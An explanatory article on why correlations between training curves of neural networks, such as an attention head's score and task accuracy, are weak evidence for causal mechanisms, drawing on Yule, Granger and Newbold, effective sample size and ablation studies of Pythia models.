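# Using correlation to test causal mechanisms when two quantities change together during neural network training

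## What are researchers correlating, and what would make the link causal?

A neural network learns through many thousands of small changes to the numbers that determine its output. Researchers who want to explain how a network came to do something, such as telling two senses of a word apart, often track two measurements during training, one of something inside the network and one of its behaviour. If the two rise together, researchers may take that as evidence that the internal change caused the change in behaviour. This inference is common in interpretability, the study of neural networks' inner workings, but it can go wrong in several ways.

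### Training, checkpoints and attention heads

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, starts with random weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3; at a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. In each training step, an algorithm computes the average loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

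A run is one complete training of one network. During a run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can later test as if each were a finished model. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. Training the same design on the same text with a different seed produces a network with different weights.

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers that each contain several attention heads. When the network processes a word, a head divides its attention among that word and the words before it, in shares that add up to 1, and carries over information from each in proportion to its share. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head that gives "marinated" a share of 0.6 when the network processes "lamb" carries over information mostly from "marinated". Researchers can record that share at every checkpoint,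 which makes it a typical internal quantity.

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott measured how closely a model's representations of an ambiguous word in different contexts matched human judgments of how related the meanings were. According to Trott's *How a model got its weights*, the match began to improve rather sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. At about the same time, two of the four heads in one layer of the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, began to attend to the disambiguating word. The other two hardly attended to it. Trott calls the changes "timelocked" but adds that this does not mean the heads are responsible for the improvement.

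### From two curves to one number

Suppose a network must choose between two senses of an ambiguous word, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and researchers track one head's average attention to the word that shows which sense is meant.

| Training step | Head's attention score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 0.7 | 85% |

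Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how nearly the points would fall on a straight line if one plotted accuracy against attention. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages of the two columns,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient runs from -1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Here it is 0.98. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies the same formula. Both columns rise at every checkpoint, so their rank correlation is exactly 1, however unevenly they rise.

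How much evidence a correlation provides depends on what the data points are. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) computes Pearson's r across the checkpoints of each run separately, averages the results over runs, and counts the runs in which r is positive. It does not treat checkpoints of one run as independent observations. This caution is right because the weights at step 2,000 are the weights at step 1,000 plus some adjustments, so five checkpoints of one run provide much less evidence than five separately trained networks.

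### What "cause" means here

Low barometer readings and storms go together because a drop in air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Philosophers use this example to introduce an account of causation that many scientists and statisticians also favour: A causes B if changing A, with everything else left alone, changes B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this idea. P(B | A = a) is the probability of B when A is observed to be a, and P(B | do(A = a)) is the probability of B when someone sets A to a. If B is a storm and A is the barometer reading, a low value of A raises the first probability but not the second. The size of a causal effect is the difference in B between setting A to one value and setting it to another, in given background circumstances.

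Most of the difficulty sits in "with the rest left alone". The philosopher James Woodward spelled the phrase out in four conditions. For an experimenter who changes the head's attention score to see what happens to accuracy, they come to roughly this:

- The experimenter's change alone fixes the score, so that its usual causes no longer influence it.
- The change does not reach accuracy by a route that bypasses the score. (A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they took a pill, whatever was in it.)
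- Nothing that prompts the change also affects accuracy by another route, as would happen if the experimenter edited only runs that were already going well.
- Other causes of accuracy keep their values, unless they lie on the path that runs through the score.

These conditions are hard to meet inside a network that is still learning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) is about networks that fit their training examples long before they can handle new ones. During training, the researchers mixed the internal representations of different examples. In one version they also held the overall size of the weights fixed, because that size was the rival explanation for the delay. This is a much better test than watching two curves change together. But the researchers concede that the mixing may have had side effects they did not measure, such as changing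 how error signals flow back through the network, and that these could account for part of the delay.

Experimenters have more control over a finished network, but their conclusions can still depend on how they intervene. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in a chess model, points out that the conclusion can change with the choice of what to disturb, what to replace it with and what to measure. The researchers therefore used six different interventions instead of relying on one.

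Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often describe correlations as if they came from interventions. Their worked example is a chatbot that refuses some requests. Even if the activity in one layer predicts refusal, that layer may not compute it, since something in an earlier layer may cause both the activity and the refusal.

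### Five explanations of the same correlation

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events correlate, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. Since the causation could run in either direction, this gives three possible explanations for the r of 0.98. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews counterexamples that philosophers have raised against his view. Two more explanations come from these counterexamples, and both occur in training data.

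The head may cause the rise in accuracy. In the mechanism the researchers have in mind, the head attends more to "marinated", which brings more information about the meat dish into the representation of "lamb". Later layers use that information, so the network picks the right sense more often.

Accuracy may drive the head, in the sense that the ability it measures can develop first and cause the head to strengthen. Researchers compute the score itself from outside the network, and the weights ordinarily don't depend on it. Suppose that later layers have already learned to use the little information about "marinated" that reaches them through other heads. Because the network can already do part of the task, extra attention to that word lowers the loss, and training strengthens the head.

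A common cause may drive both attention and accuracy. Suppose the network's representation of the word "marinated" improves. The head can then pick out the word more easily, and a separate component that doesn't use the head can now answer correctly. Reichenbach's principle adds the testable condition that a common cause C must "screen off" its effects A and B from each other, so that P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C). In this example, attention would no longer predict accuracy among networks with equally good representations of the word.

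The two may merely share a trend. The philosopher Elliott Sober noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate even though neither affects the other and they have no obvious common cause. Similarly, the head's attention may grow because it helps with some unrelated prediction, while accuracy grows because of components elsewhere. Training is a common cause of both in a loose sense, since every step adjusts the weights to lower one loss. But if the curves have a more specific common cause, such as the representation of "marinated", an experimenter could shift both by altering it, whereas if they only share a trend, an experimenter could hold one back and the other would keep rising. Real cases will often fall somewhere in between.

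Finally, the two measures may correlate without either causing the other because their definitions overlap. Suppose the researchers average the head's attention to the disambiguating word over all test sentences, but enter a zero wherever the network answers wrongly. Even if the head gives that word 0.6 of its attention in every sentence at every checkpoint, the score will equal 0.6 times the accuracy, and r will be exactly 1. An internal quantity that researchers compute from the model's own predictions can have the same flaw in a less visible form.

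If an experimenter increased the head's attention and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise only if the head affects it. More than one explanation can be true, though. A head may contribute a little to accuracy while a shared trend produces most of the correlation, and r alone does not show how much comes from each.

### Producing a behaviour and causing it to develop

"The head causes the accuracy" can mean that the head produces the behaviour in a given checkpoint, so disabling it there would lower accuracy. It can also mean that the head's formation during training caused the behaviour to develop, so if the head had not formed, the network would have learned the task later, less well, or not at all.

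To test whether a component produces a behaviour, researchers usually disable the component and measure what the network loses, a method called ablation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ablation as showing whether a component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers copy its activity from an input that contains the relevant information into the processing of one that does not, and see whether the behaviour appears.

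Rivière and Trott ablated attention heads at each checkpoint. On average, disabling the heads that attend to the disambiguating word lowered performance more than disabling other heads did. Early in training it made no difference, as expected, because the network could not yet do the task. So the timelocked heads did contribute to performance, but disabling them never made it collapse, and in the last layers of a larger model the effect was mostly indistinguishable from that of disabling other heads. Trott attributes this to redundancy, since losing one head has little effect when several do similar work.

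The small model also shows how the two causal claims differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports that ablating one of the model's two heads lowered performance earlier in training, while ablating the other lowered it in later stages. A researcher with only the last checkpoint would credit the later head and could easily miss the one that mattered while the ability was developing. Even ablations at every checkpoint don't show how a head affects development, because each one tests whether the network relies on the head at that moment, not what the network would have learned without it.

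Induction heads continue repeated sequences in a text. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating one in the final model does not show that the formation of these heads caused the capability to develop. Showing that requires interfering with their formation during training. One way to do this is a forked run, in which researchers start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, change a single factor in one of them, and compare the resulting networks.

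### Why study training and not only the finished model

Although correlations over training are ambiguous, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, has argued for several years against ignoring training and experimenting only on the finished network. Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares networks to organisms. The human tailbone has lost its original function, and much DNA has no effect on the body that carries it. A network may likewise contain structures that never served a purpose, or that served one only early in training, when language models behave much like simple tables of word sequences. Someone who studies only the finished network can easily mistake such a structure for a working part.

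Ablation does not fully protect against the mistake. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra notes that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so that switching it off does damage regardless of the neuron's function. Training history offers a further check. If a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together.

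In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, argue more broadly that researchers should ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" An account of the training process can apply to every model it produces, and may show how to prevent an unwanted behaviour instead of patching it afterwards. Their example of a leftover from training is the neuron that responds to a single class of image. Such neurons seemed key to how image classifiers work until researchers found that they lowered performance.

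A correlation over training counts as evidence because we expect structure and function to arise together, but that expectation is only a rough guide. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism can form gradually while the behaviour it supports appears all at once, so a poor match between two curves does not necessarily rule out a hypothesis. A good match does not prove one either. In an essay that is enthusiastic about studying training, Saphra still writes, "Causal claims require interventions!"

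## Why do unrelated training curves correlate so strongly?

In the invented example of the attention head and the ambiguous word, attention correlated with accuracy at 0.98 over five checkpoints. Attention correlates even more strongly, at 0.99, with the table's row numbers, 1 to 5. Any quantity that rises steadily would correlate with attention about as strongly, whatever it measures. Statisticians found this problem in social and economic data a century ago, and most of what they learned applies to training curves, with one important difference.

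### Yule's nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between the yearly death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England, both of which fell between 1866 and 1911. For 46 independent observations of two unrelated quantities, the correlation coefficient has a standard deviation of only 1/√46, or about 0.15. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a high value arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule still considered the correlation meaningless. He imagined an enthusiast explaining both declines by the progress of science, and remarked that with a little ingenuity one can rationalise almost anything. A researcher who finds an attention head whose attention tracks accuracy during training can usually think of a mechanism too.

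The ordinary test assumes that observations are independent, so a high value one year doesn't make a high value the next year more likely. To see what happens without this assumption, Yule drew random numbers between -9 and 9 and correlated pairs of unrelated ten-number series.

- When the series were simply the numbers as drawn, r clustered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, as theory predicts.
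- When each series was a running total of the numbers drawn, the standard deviation rose to 0.51, and nearly a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.6.
- When the series were smoother still, so that a rise tended to follow a rise, over a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.9 and about 58% were beyond ±0.8. Values near zero, the true answer, were among the rarest.

A short stretch of a smooth series nearly always rises or falls. Two such stretches have a correlation near 1 if they move in the same direction and near -1 if they move in opposite directions. Yule illustrated this with two sine waves that have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a tenth of a cycle, their correlation is close to 1 or -1 for almost any position of the window.

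Yule concluded that records such as the marriage figures were far too short, and that the correlation would disappear if one could observe both quantities for much longer. Researchers who study training usually can't do this, because accuracy on a task tends to rise from chance level only once per run, and that rise is what they want to explain.

### Series that wander

In a random walk, each value equals the one before it plus a random step. Share prices behave roughly this way. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and fitted a line that predicted one walk from the other. A standard test at the 5% level should give false positives for about five of these pairs, but it gave them for about three-quarters. Keeping the false-positive rate at 5% would have required a threshold of 11.2 for the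 test statistic, instead of the usual 2.0.

Economists call this spurious regression, and adding predictors makes it worse. When Granger and Newbold used five random walks to predict an unrelated one, the test came out significant 96% of the time, and the five walks appeared to explain more than half of the variation on average. The same problem can arise when researchers use several internal quantities to predict one accuracy curve.

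Longer series do not solve the problem. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the correlation between two independent random walks has a variance that approaches 0.2405 as the walks get longer, a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from -0.83 to 0.83. With 10,000 independent observations, the same range would be about -0.02 to 0.02. Length makes no difference because a random walk looks much the same at every scale. If a plot of 10,000 steps is shrunk to the size of a plot of 100, its long swings look just like those of the shorter walk.

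Rank correlations have the same problem, even though they ignore the size of the swings. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, showed that Spearman's coefficient has a limiting standard deviation of 0.47, hardly less than Pearson's. The figure for Kendall's coefficient, which compares the order of the two series at every pair of time points, is 0.33, but its values generally run lower. At 2,000 steps, the standard 5% tests for both coefficients gave false positives about 94% of the time. For a true error rate of 5%, the threshold for Spearman's coefficient would have had to be 0.81 instead of 0.04.

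Ernst and colleagues prefer to call these correlations "volatile", because "spurious" suggests that a hidden third series drives the other two. Two independent random walks have no common cause. They correlate because each drifts, and two drifting series will usually move in the same direction or in opposite directions to some extent.

### Curves that share a trend

Most training curves look more like a fixed trend with some noise than like a random walk, because the training algorithm pushes the loss down in every run, accuracy tends to go up, and many internal quantities also follow a typical course. If the curves were random walks, which have no preferred direction, a head's attention might correlate with accuracy at 0.8 in one run and at -0.5 in the next. Some quantities probably do drift like random walks, such as a single weight that barely affects the loss.

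*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* counts the runs in which r is positive. This is a good safeguard against correlations caused by wandering, since two independent random walks correlate positively only half the time. But it doesn't protect against a shared trend, which will make r positive in run after run.

Johansen (2007) shows in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that the correlation r between two random walks does not converge to a fixed value, however long the series are. He also shows that for two series with straight-line trends, r tends to 1 when the trends slope the same way and to -1 when they slope in opposite directions, even if the fluctuations around the trends are unrelated.

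Training curves level off instead of rising forever, so for them the correlation stops short of 1. Suppose that an internal quantity x and a measured output y both follow the same trend f(t), each with its own independent noise:

$$x_i = f(t_i) + e_i, \qquad y_i = f(t_i) + u_i$$

Let V be the variance of the trend across the checkpoints, and s the variance of each noise term. The noise in x has nothing to do with the trend or with the noise in y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is just V. It does add s to the variance of x, and the noise in y does the same for y. With many checkpoints, therefore,

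$$r \;\to\; \frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(x)\operatorname{var}(y)}} = \frac{V}{V+s}$$

A typical learning curve rises fast and then flattens, like f(t) = 1 - exp(-5t), with t running from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. For evenly spaced checkpoints,

$$V = \int_0^1 e^{-10t}\,dt - \left(\int_0^1 e^{-5t}\,dt\right)^2 \approx 0.1000 - 0.0395 = 0.0605$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, then s = 0.0025 and r is 0.0605/0.0630, or about 0.96, although neither quantity affects the other.

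The formula also explains Johansen's result for straight lines. The longer a straight line continues, the larger V becomes, while s stays the same, so the ratio approaches 1.

A real link between attention and accuracy would barely raise r, because almost all of r comes from the trend. Suppose the two noise terms have correlation c, perhaps because a chance increase in attention at one checkpoint also improves accuracy there. Then r approaches (V + cs)/(V + s). In the example, r is 1.00 if the fluctuations match perfectly, 0.96 if they are unrelated and 0.92 if they are exactly opposed. r would also be just as high whether or not attention caused the trend in accuracy.

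The correlation depends heavily on which part of training the researchers include. In the second half of the run, from t = 0.5 to t = 1, the curve is nearly flat and V is only 0.0004, so the same two quantities with the same noise correlate at about 0.15. The correlation of 0.96 over the whole run mostly reflects the early rise in both quantities.

Reducing measurement noise also raises r. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, r would be 0.86. If the researchers smoothed both curves by averaging each value with its four nearest neighbours, the noise variance s would fall to a fifth of its value and r would rise to about 0.97, but they would have learned nothing new about how the two quantities are related. Testing each checkpoint on more examples has a similar effect.

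The two curves can also correlate strongly when their trends have different shapes. If y rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 while x follows the exponential curve, both with noise of 0.05, r is still about 0.83. Pearson's coefficient doesn't depend on units, and if one curve falls while the other rises, as loss does when accuracy improves, only the sign of r changes.

Johansen blames part of the confusion on vocabulary. Statisticians distinguish a sample average from the expected value it estimates, but they use "correlation" both for the number computed from data and for the property of the process behind the data. In the example, the number computed over one run is 0.96. But if someone trained a thousand such networks and compared x with y at a single step, only the noise would differ between networks, and the correlation would be about zero. Johansen mentions that the economist Kevin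 Hoover replied in a similar way to Sober's example of Venetian sea levels and bread prices. Sober assumed that the two truly correlate, but the evidence was a coefficient computed from two series that both trend upwards.

### Why extra checkpoints add little evidence

When two curves share a trend, saving more checkpoints only makes r converge to V/(V + s). Even without a trend, extra checkpoints add little information. Granger and Newbold give the example of a smooth series with twenty values, where a twenty-first adds very little.

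The loss of information is easiest to calculate for a first-order autoregressive series. Each value in such a series is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise:

$$x_i = a\,x_{i-1} + \text{noise}$$

The fraction a, here between 0 and 1, is also the autocorrelation between neighbouring values. The autocorrelation is a² between values two steps apart, a³ between values three steps apart, and so on. Such a series keeps returning to its average, unlike a random walk, where a equals 1.

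If two unrelated series of this kind have autocorrelations a and b, the variance of r is no longer 1/n. It is approximately 1/n times the sum of the products of the two autocorrelations at every distance, forwards and backwards:

$$\operatorname{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2ab + 2a^2b^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance:

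$$N = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett. It is still used, for example in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*, which applies it to satellite data.

With 100 checkpoints and autocorrelations of 0.9, ab is 0.81, so N is 100 × 0.19/1.81, or about 10. To find the value that r must exceed to be significant, researchers usually compute

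$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compare it with a standard table. For 100 independent checkpoints, r passes the 5% cut-off at about 0.20. For 10, the cut-off is about 0.6. A correlation of 0.4 would look overwhelming by the first standard and unremarkable by the second.

Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help, because neighbouring checkpoints then become more alike. The table shows the effect of saving more checkpoints from the same run with everything else unchanged.

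| Checkpoints saved | Autocorrelation between neighbours | Ordinary 5% cut-off | Effective sample size | Corrected 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 10.5 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 10.5 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 10.5 | 0.62 |

The twentyfold increase in checkpoints adds practically no evidence, but it lowers the ordinary cut-off so far that almost any correlation will pass. A longer run would help. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that for two independent series of this type, r follows a normal distribution around zero once the series are long enough, and the effective sample size grows in proportion to the length. Twenty checkpoints with autocorrelations of 0.9 count as only about two independent ones, and Granger and Newbold calculate that the average r² between unrelated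 series would then be 0.47, or an r of about ±0.7.

The formula contains the product of a and b, so autocorrelation in only one of the series doesn't reduce N. If b is zero, N equals n. This is because the numerator of r adds up the products of the two series' deviations from their averages. If both series change slowly, a positive product at one checkpoint is likely to be followed by positive products at the next few. If y varies randomly from one checkpoint to the next, the products keep changing sign and cancel out, no matter how slowly x changes.

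### Where the formula fails

The effective sample size is correct only for stationary series. A series is stationary, roughly, if its probability distribution does not change over time (Yuan and Shou, 2024, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*). Accuracy during training is not stationary, since it starts at the level of guessing and ends well above it.

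The two exponential curves show how misleading the result can be. With 100 checkpoints, the autocorrelation between neighbours is about 0.9 for each curve, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 10 and a cut-off of a little over 0.6. The correlation of 0.96 is well above that. Both curves were bound to rise, so their agreement is not a notable coincidence. The calculation treats it as one because it assumes, in effect, that each curve could as easily have drifted down as up.

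Abrupt changes cause a different problem. Suppose x jumps from 0 to 1 30% of the way through a run, y does the same at 50%, and both are otherwise flat, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. Their correlation is about 0.56. The autocorrelations between neighbours are about 0.8, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 19 and a cut-off of 0.45. The correlation also passes this test, even though each quantity changed only once, and they changed at different times. The formula fails because it relies on autocorrelation fading with distance, from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51, whereas after a jump a value stays similar to every later value. Phase changes are often what interests researchers most, so they should be especially wary of the formula there.

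Even for stationary series, one has to estimate a and b from the data. Yule warned that most of the series statisticians had were too short for this, and a few dozen checkpoints will often be too few as well. The formula also assumes that the two series are unrelated. That is fine for testing whether they are related, but Afyouni and colleagues show that when they are, the formula gives the wrong margin of error for the strength of the relationship.

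### Neurons that track the price of Bitcoin

Neuroscientists face nearly the same problem as interpretability researchers when they record many units at once and look for those whose activity follows a variable of interest. To see how many false matches this produces, Afyouni and colleagues correlated the brain-scan signal from one region of one person's brain with the signals from 114 regions of another person's brain. About six regions should have passed a 5% significance test by chance, but 40 passed the ordinary test. Only three passed after the researchers accounted for autocorrelation in each signal and delayed correlations between signals.

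Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, made the point on a much larger scale. Meijer took the Allen Institute's published recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice that were looking at images, and correlated each neuron's minute-by-minute firing rate with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant at the 5% level for 70.5% of the neurons. For Ethereum, the figure was 68.8%.

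When Meijer replaced the price with random numbers, 4.9% of the neurons correlated significantly with them, about what a test at the 5% level should give by chance. The firing rates were as autocorrelated as before, but the random numbers were not autocorrelated, so the products of the two series' deviations from their means cancelled out.

Researchers who run thousands of tests often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With this correction, 34.7% of the neurons still correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but each test was itself invalid because it treated every minute as an independent observation. Another common check, shuffling the prices in time, still left 41.5% of the neurons significant because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation that caused the problem.

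A language model has far more components than Meijer had neurons to analyze, so researchers who rank every component by how well it tracks accuracy during training will find many close matches. False matches may also be harder to spot than Meijer's correlation between mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices, because a head that attends to the right word and strengthens as accuracy improves could plausibly cause the improvement.

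Meijer also tested which price movements were responsible for the correlations. Far fewer neurons correlated with the price after the slow trend, which took hours to unfold, was removed, while removing the faster movements slightly increased the number. Mouse neurons and Bitcoin can drift in either direction, and the correlations in Meijer's data were centred on zero. In a training run, by contrast, the slow component is larger, and many quantities drift in the same direction in every run.

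## How is a correlation used to support or discount a mechanism, and what thresholds apply?

Interpretability researchers mostly use correlations over training to choose which components to test by ablation. A network has dozens or thousands of components, and ablating each one at every checkpoint takes a long time, so it makes sense to start with those whose curves follow performance. Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* goes from correlation to ablation in this way, with enough detail to show what each step adds.

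### Picking two heads out of 24

The study uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The smallest model, with 14 million weights, has 24 attention heads and 154 checkpoints. The researchers also looked closely at 20 checkpoints of a model with 410 million weights and 384 heads.

The researchers measured performance on 504 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the noun's two meanings were, from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the distance between the model's two representations of the noun in each pair, then fitted a line to predict the ratings from the distances. The performance score is the share of the variance in the ratings that the distances explain. At the end of training, it was 0.15 for the small model and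 0.52 for the larger one, while agreement between human raters was 0.64.

For each head at each checkpoint, they then averaged the attention from the noun to the disambiguating word. They regressed the performance score on that attention separately for each head, with checkpoints as the data points. With a single predictor, the share of variance explained is r², so this amounts to correlating the two curves.

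If no head mattered, valid tests at the 5% level would still pick out about one head in the small model and 19 in the larger one. The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. Neither this nor the Bonferroni correction fixes tests that treat neighbouring checkpoints as independent.

Heads 1 and 2 in the small model's third layer showed strong positive relationships with performance. The paper reports that some heads' attention accounts for as much as 77% of the variance in performance over training (r ≈ 0.88), but it does not identify the head or the model behind that figure. In the small model, the logarithm of the training step alone accounts for about 85% (r = 0.92). If the 77% comes from the small model, then the training step predicted performance better than any head's attention did.

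The spacing of the checkpoints makes a high correlation easy to get. Only 12 of the small model's 154 checkpoints come before step 2,000, and by then its performance was close to its final level. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between those 12 checkpoints and the 142 later ones, so any head that changed permanently at around step 1,000 would correlate strongly with performance. Performance also dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000. A head whose attention dipped at the same time would be more interesting than one whose attention only rose, because a steady trend over training can't explain a shared dip.

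Putting a head's attention and the log training step into the same regression would have helped. The researchers did this for another measure, how strongly the model prefers "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", and the preference still predicted performance, but they did not do it for the heads. At this stage the evidence justified treating the two heads as candidates, which is how the researchers describe them.

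### From candidates to causes

The disambiguating word always came directly before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous word would get a high score. Rivière and Trott checked for this in three ways.

- They subtracted each head's average attention to the previous word in general. Both heads still attended more to the disambiguating word at some checkpoints, but by the end of training only head 2 did.
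- They inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 switched mostly to "of".
- They used verbs or other nouns as the clue. In the small model, largely different heads responded, most of them in layer 6.

Head 2 had the strongest attention to the disambiguating word of any head in the small model, at 0.76, but it seems mostly to attend to whichever word comes just before. Its general attention to the previous word also rose at around step 2,000, so this would have correlated with performance too. Correlation can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same head if both produce the same curve. The stress tests can, but they don't show whether the head affects performance. Trott also cautions against calling these "disambiguation heads".

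For that, the researchers ablated the heads at every checkpoint. They either zeroed the weights that direct a head's attention, so that its attention no longer depended on the words' content, or reset them to their values at step 1. As controls, they ablated heads 3 and 4 in the same layer, whose attention to the disambiguating word had not risen with performance.

In the small model, zeroing the candidates lowered the performance score by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls. As a share of the intact model's score, the extra loss was 21 percentage points, and 33 points with the step-1 weights. This is good evidence that the two candidate heads contribute to performance in the checkpoints where they were ablated, but much weaker evidence that correlation is a reliable way to find such heads, since the comparison involves only four heads in one layer. Measuring that reliability would require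 ablating all 24 heads and checking whether those with higher correlations contribute more to performance.

The evidence from the larger model is weaker. The researchers chose six heads there by averaging five standardised scores, one of which was the strength of the relationship with performance over training. Averaged over layers, zeroing a chosen head lowered the score by only 0.001 more than zeroing a control. This effect was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it was about a thirtieth of the effect in the small model. In the layer that performed best, zeroing a chosen head made no detectable difference.

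The researchers also repeated the correlational analysis on nine more runs of the small model with different seeds. Attention and performance rose at similar steps in all of them. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

### How strong is strong enough?

*Start Making Sense(s)* sets no minimum correlation for a candidate head. Other studies do set a minimum, but the values differ, and the studies usually don't explain why they chose them.

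Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, trained pairs of small image classifiers with almost identical starting weights to see how soon their accuracy curves would stop resembling each other. They compared the curves in windows of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), after subtracting a straight line from each. They counted the curves as decorrelated if the correlation r was within the range they got by shifting one curve in time, was not significant at the 5% level, and was below 0.5 in size. They give no reason for the 0.5 threshold, and it has no effect, because with 20 points any r that fails the significance test is already below 0.44 in size.

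*CapTrack* (2026), which measures what language models forget during later training, counts a rank correlation below 0.3 as weak. By that standard, 67% of its pairs of measures are weakly correlated, and the paper concludes that the measures mostly capture different things. It doesn't justify the 0.3 threshold where it uses it. A correlation of 0.4 over 20 points would count as "moderate" in this study but "decorrelated" in another study.

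No fixed threshold for r, however well justified, separates a mechanism from a coincidence in training curves, because two unrelated quantities that share a trend can easily correlate at 0.96.

### Significance and agreement between runs

Significance thresholds at least have a stated rationale. If the two quantities are unrelated and the points are independent, r will exceed the 5% cut-off in one case out of twenty. The cut-off depends heavily on the number of points.

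| Independent points | 5% cut-off for r, in either direction |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 154 | 0.16 |

The true cut-off is higher for checkpoints because their effective sample size is smaller than the number of checkpoints. The 5% level is a convention for how often researchers will tolerate mistaking chance for a real correlation. It doesn't indicate how large an effect a mechanism should have.

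*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) takes the dependence between checkpoints into account. For each of 43 pairs of components, it correlates a measure of the loss's curvature with a measure of how strongly the two components interact, over 148 checkpoints. To estimate the uncertainty of the typical correlation, the researchers build 1,000 artificial series from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive checkpoints and recalculate the correlation for each series. Using blocks preserves most of the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints. The 95% interval stays above zero with blocks of 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints. The method can't account for a trend that lasts for the whole of training, because such a trend is longer than any block, so the study has to adjust for the training step separately.

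Researchers can also check whether r has the same sign in separate runs. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, r was positive in all 90 runs of one comparison. If r were positive in a fraction p of all possible runs, the chance of 90 positives would be p⁹⁰, which drops to 2.5% at p = 0.96. The 95% interval for p therefore starts at 0.96. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.66 for nine out of nine runs and 0.40 for four out of four. These intervals are reliable because separate runs are nearly independent. But they concern only the sign of r, and a trend shared by the two quantities in every run would also produce a consistent sign.

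### Cut-offs inside the measures

Researchers apply some thresholds before they compute a correlation. For example, they might count the heads whose attention score for the disambiguating word exceeds a cut-off. The invented head whose score rose from 0.1 to 0.7 over five checkpoints would first be counted at step 2,000 with a cut-off of 0.3, and at step 4,000 with a cut-off of 0.5. Either cut-off turns the gradual rise in score into a jump in the count, and the choice of cut-off determines when the jump occurs.

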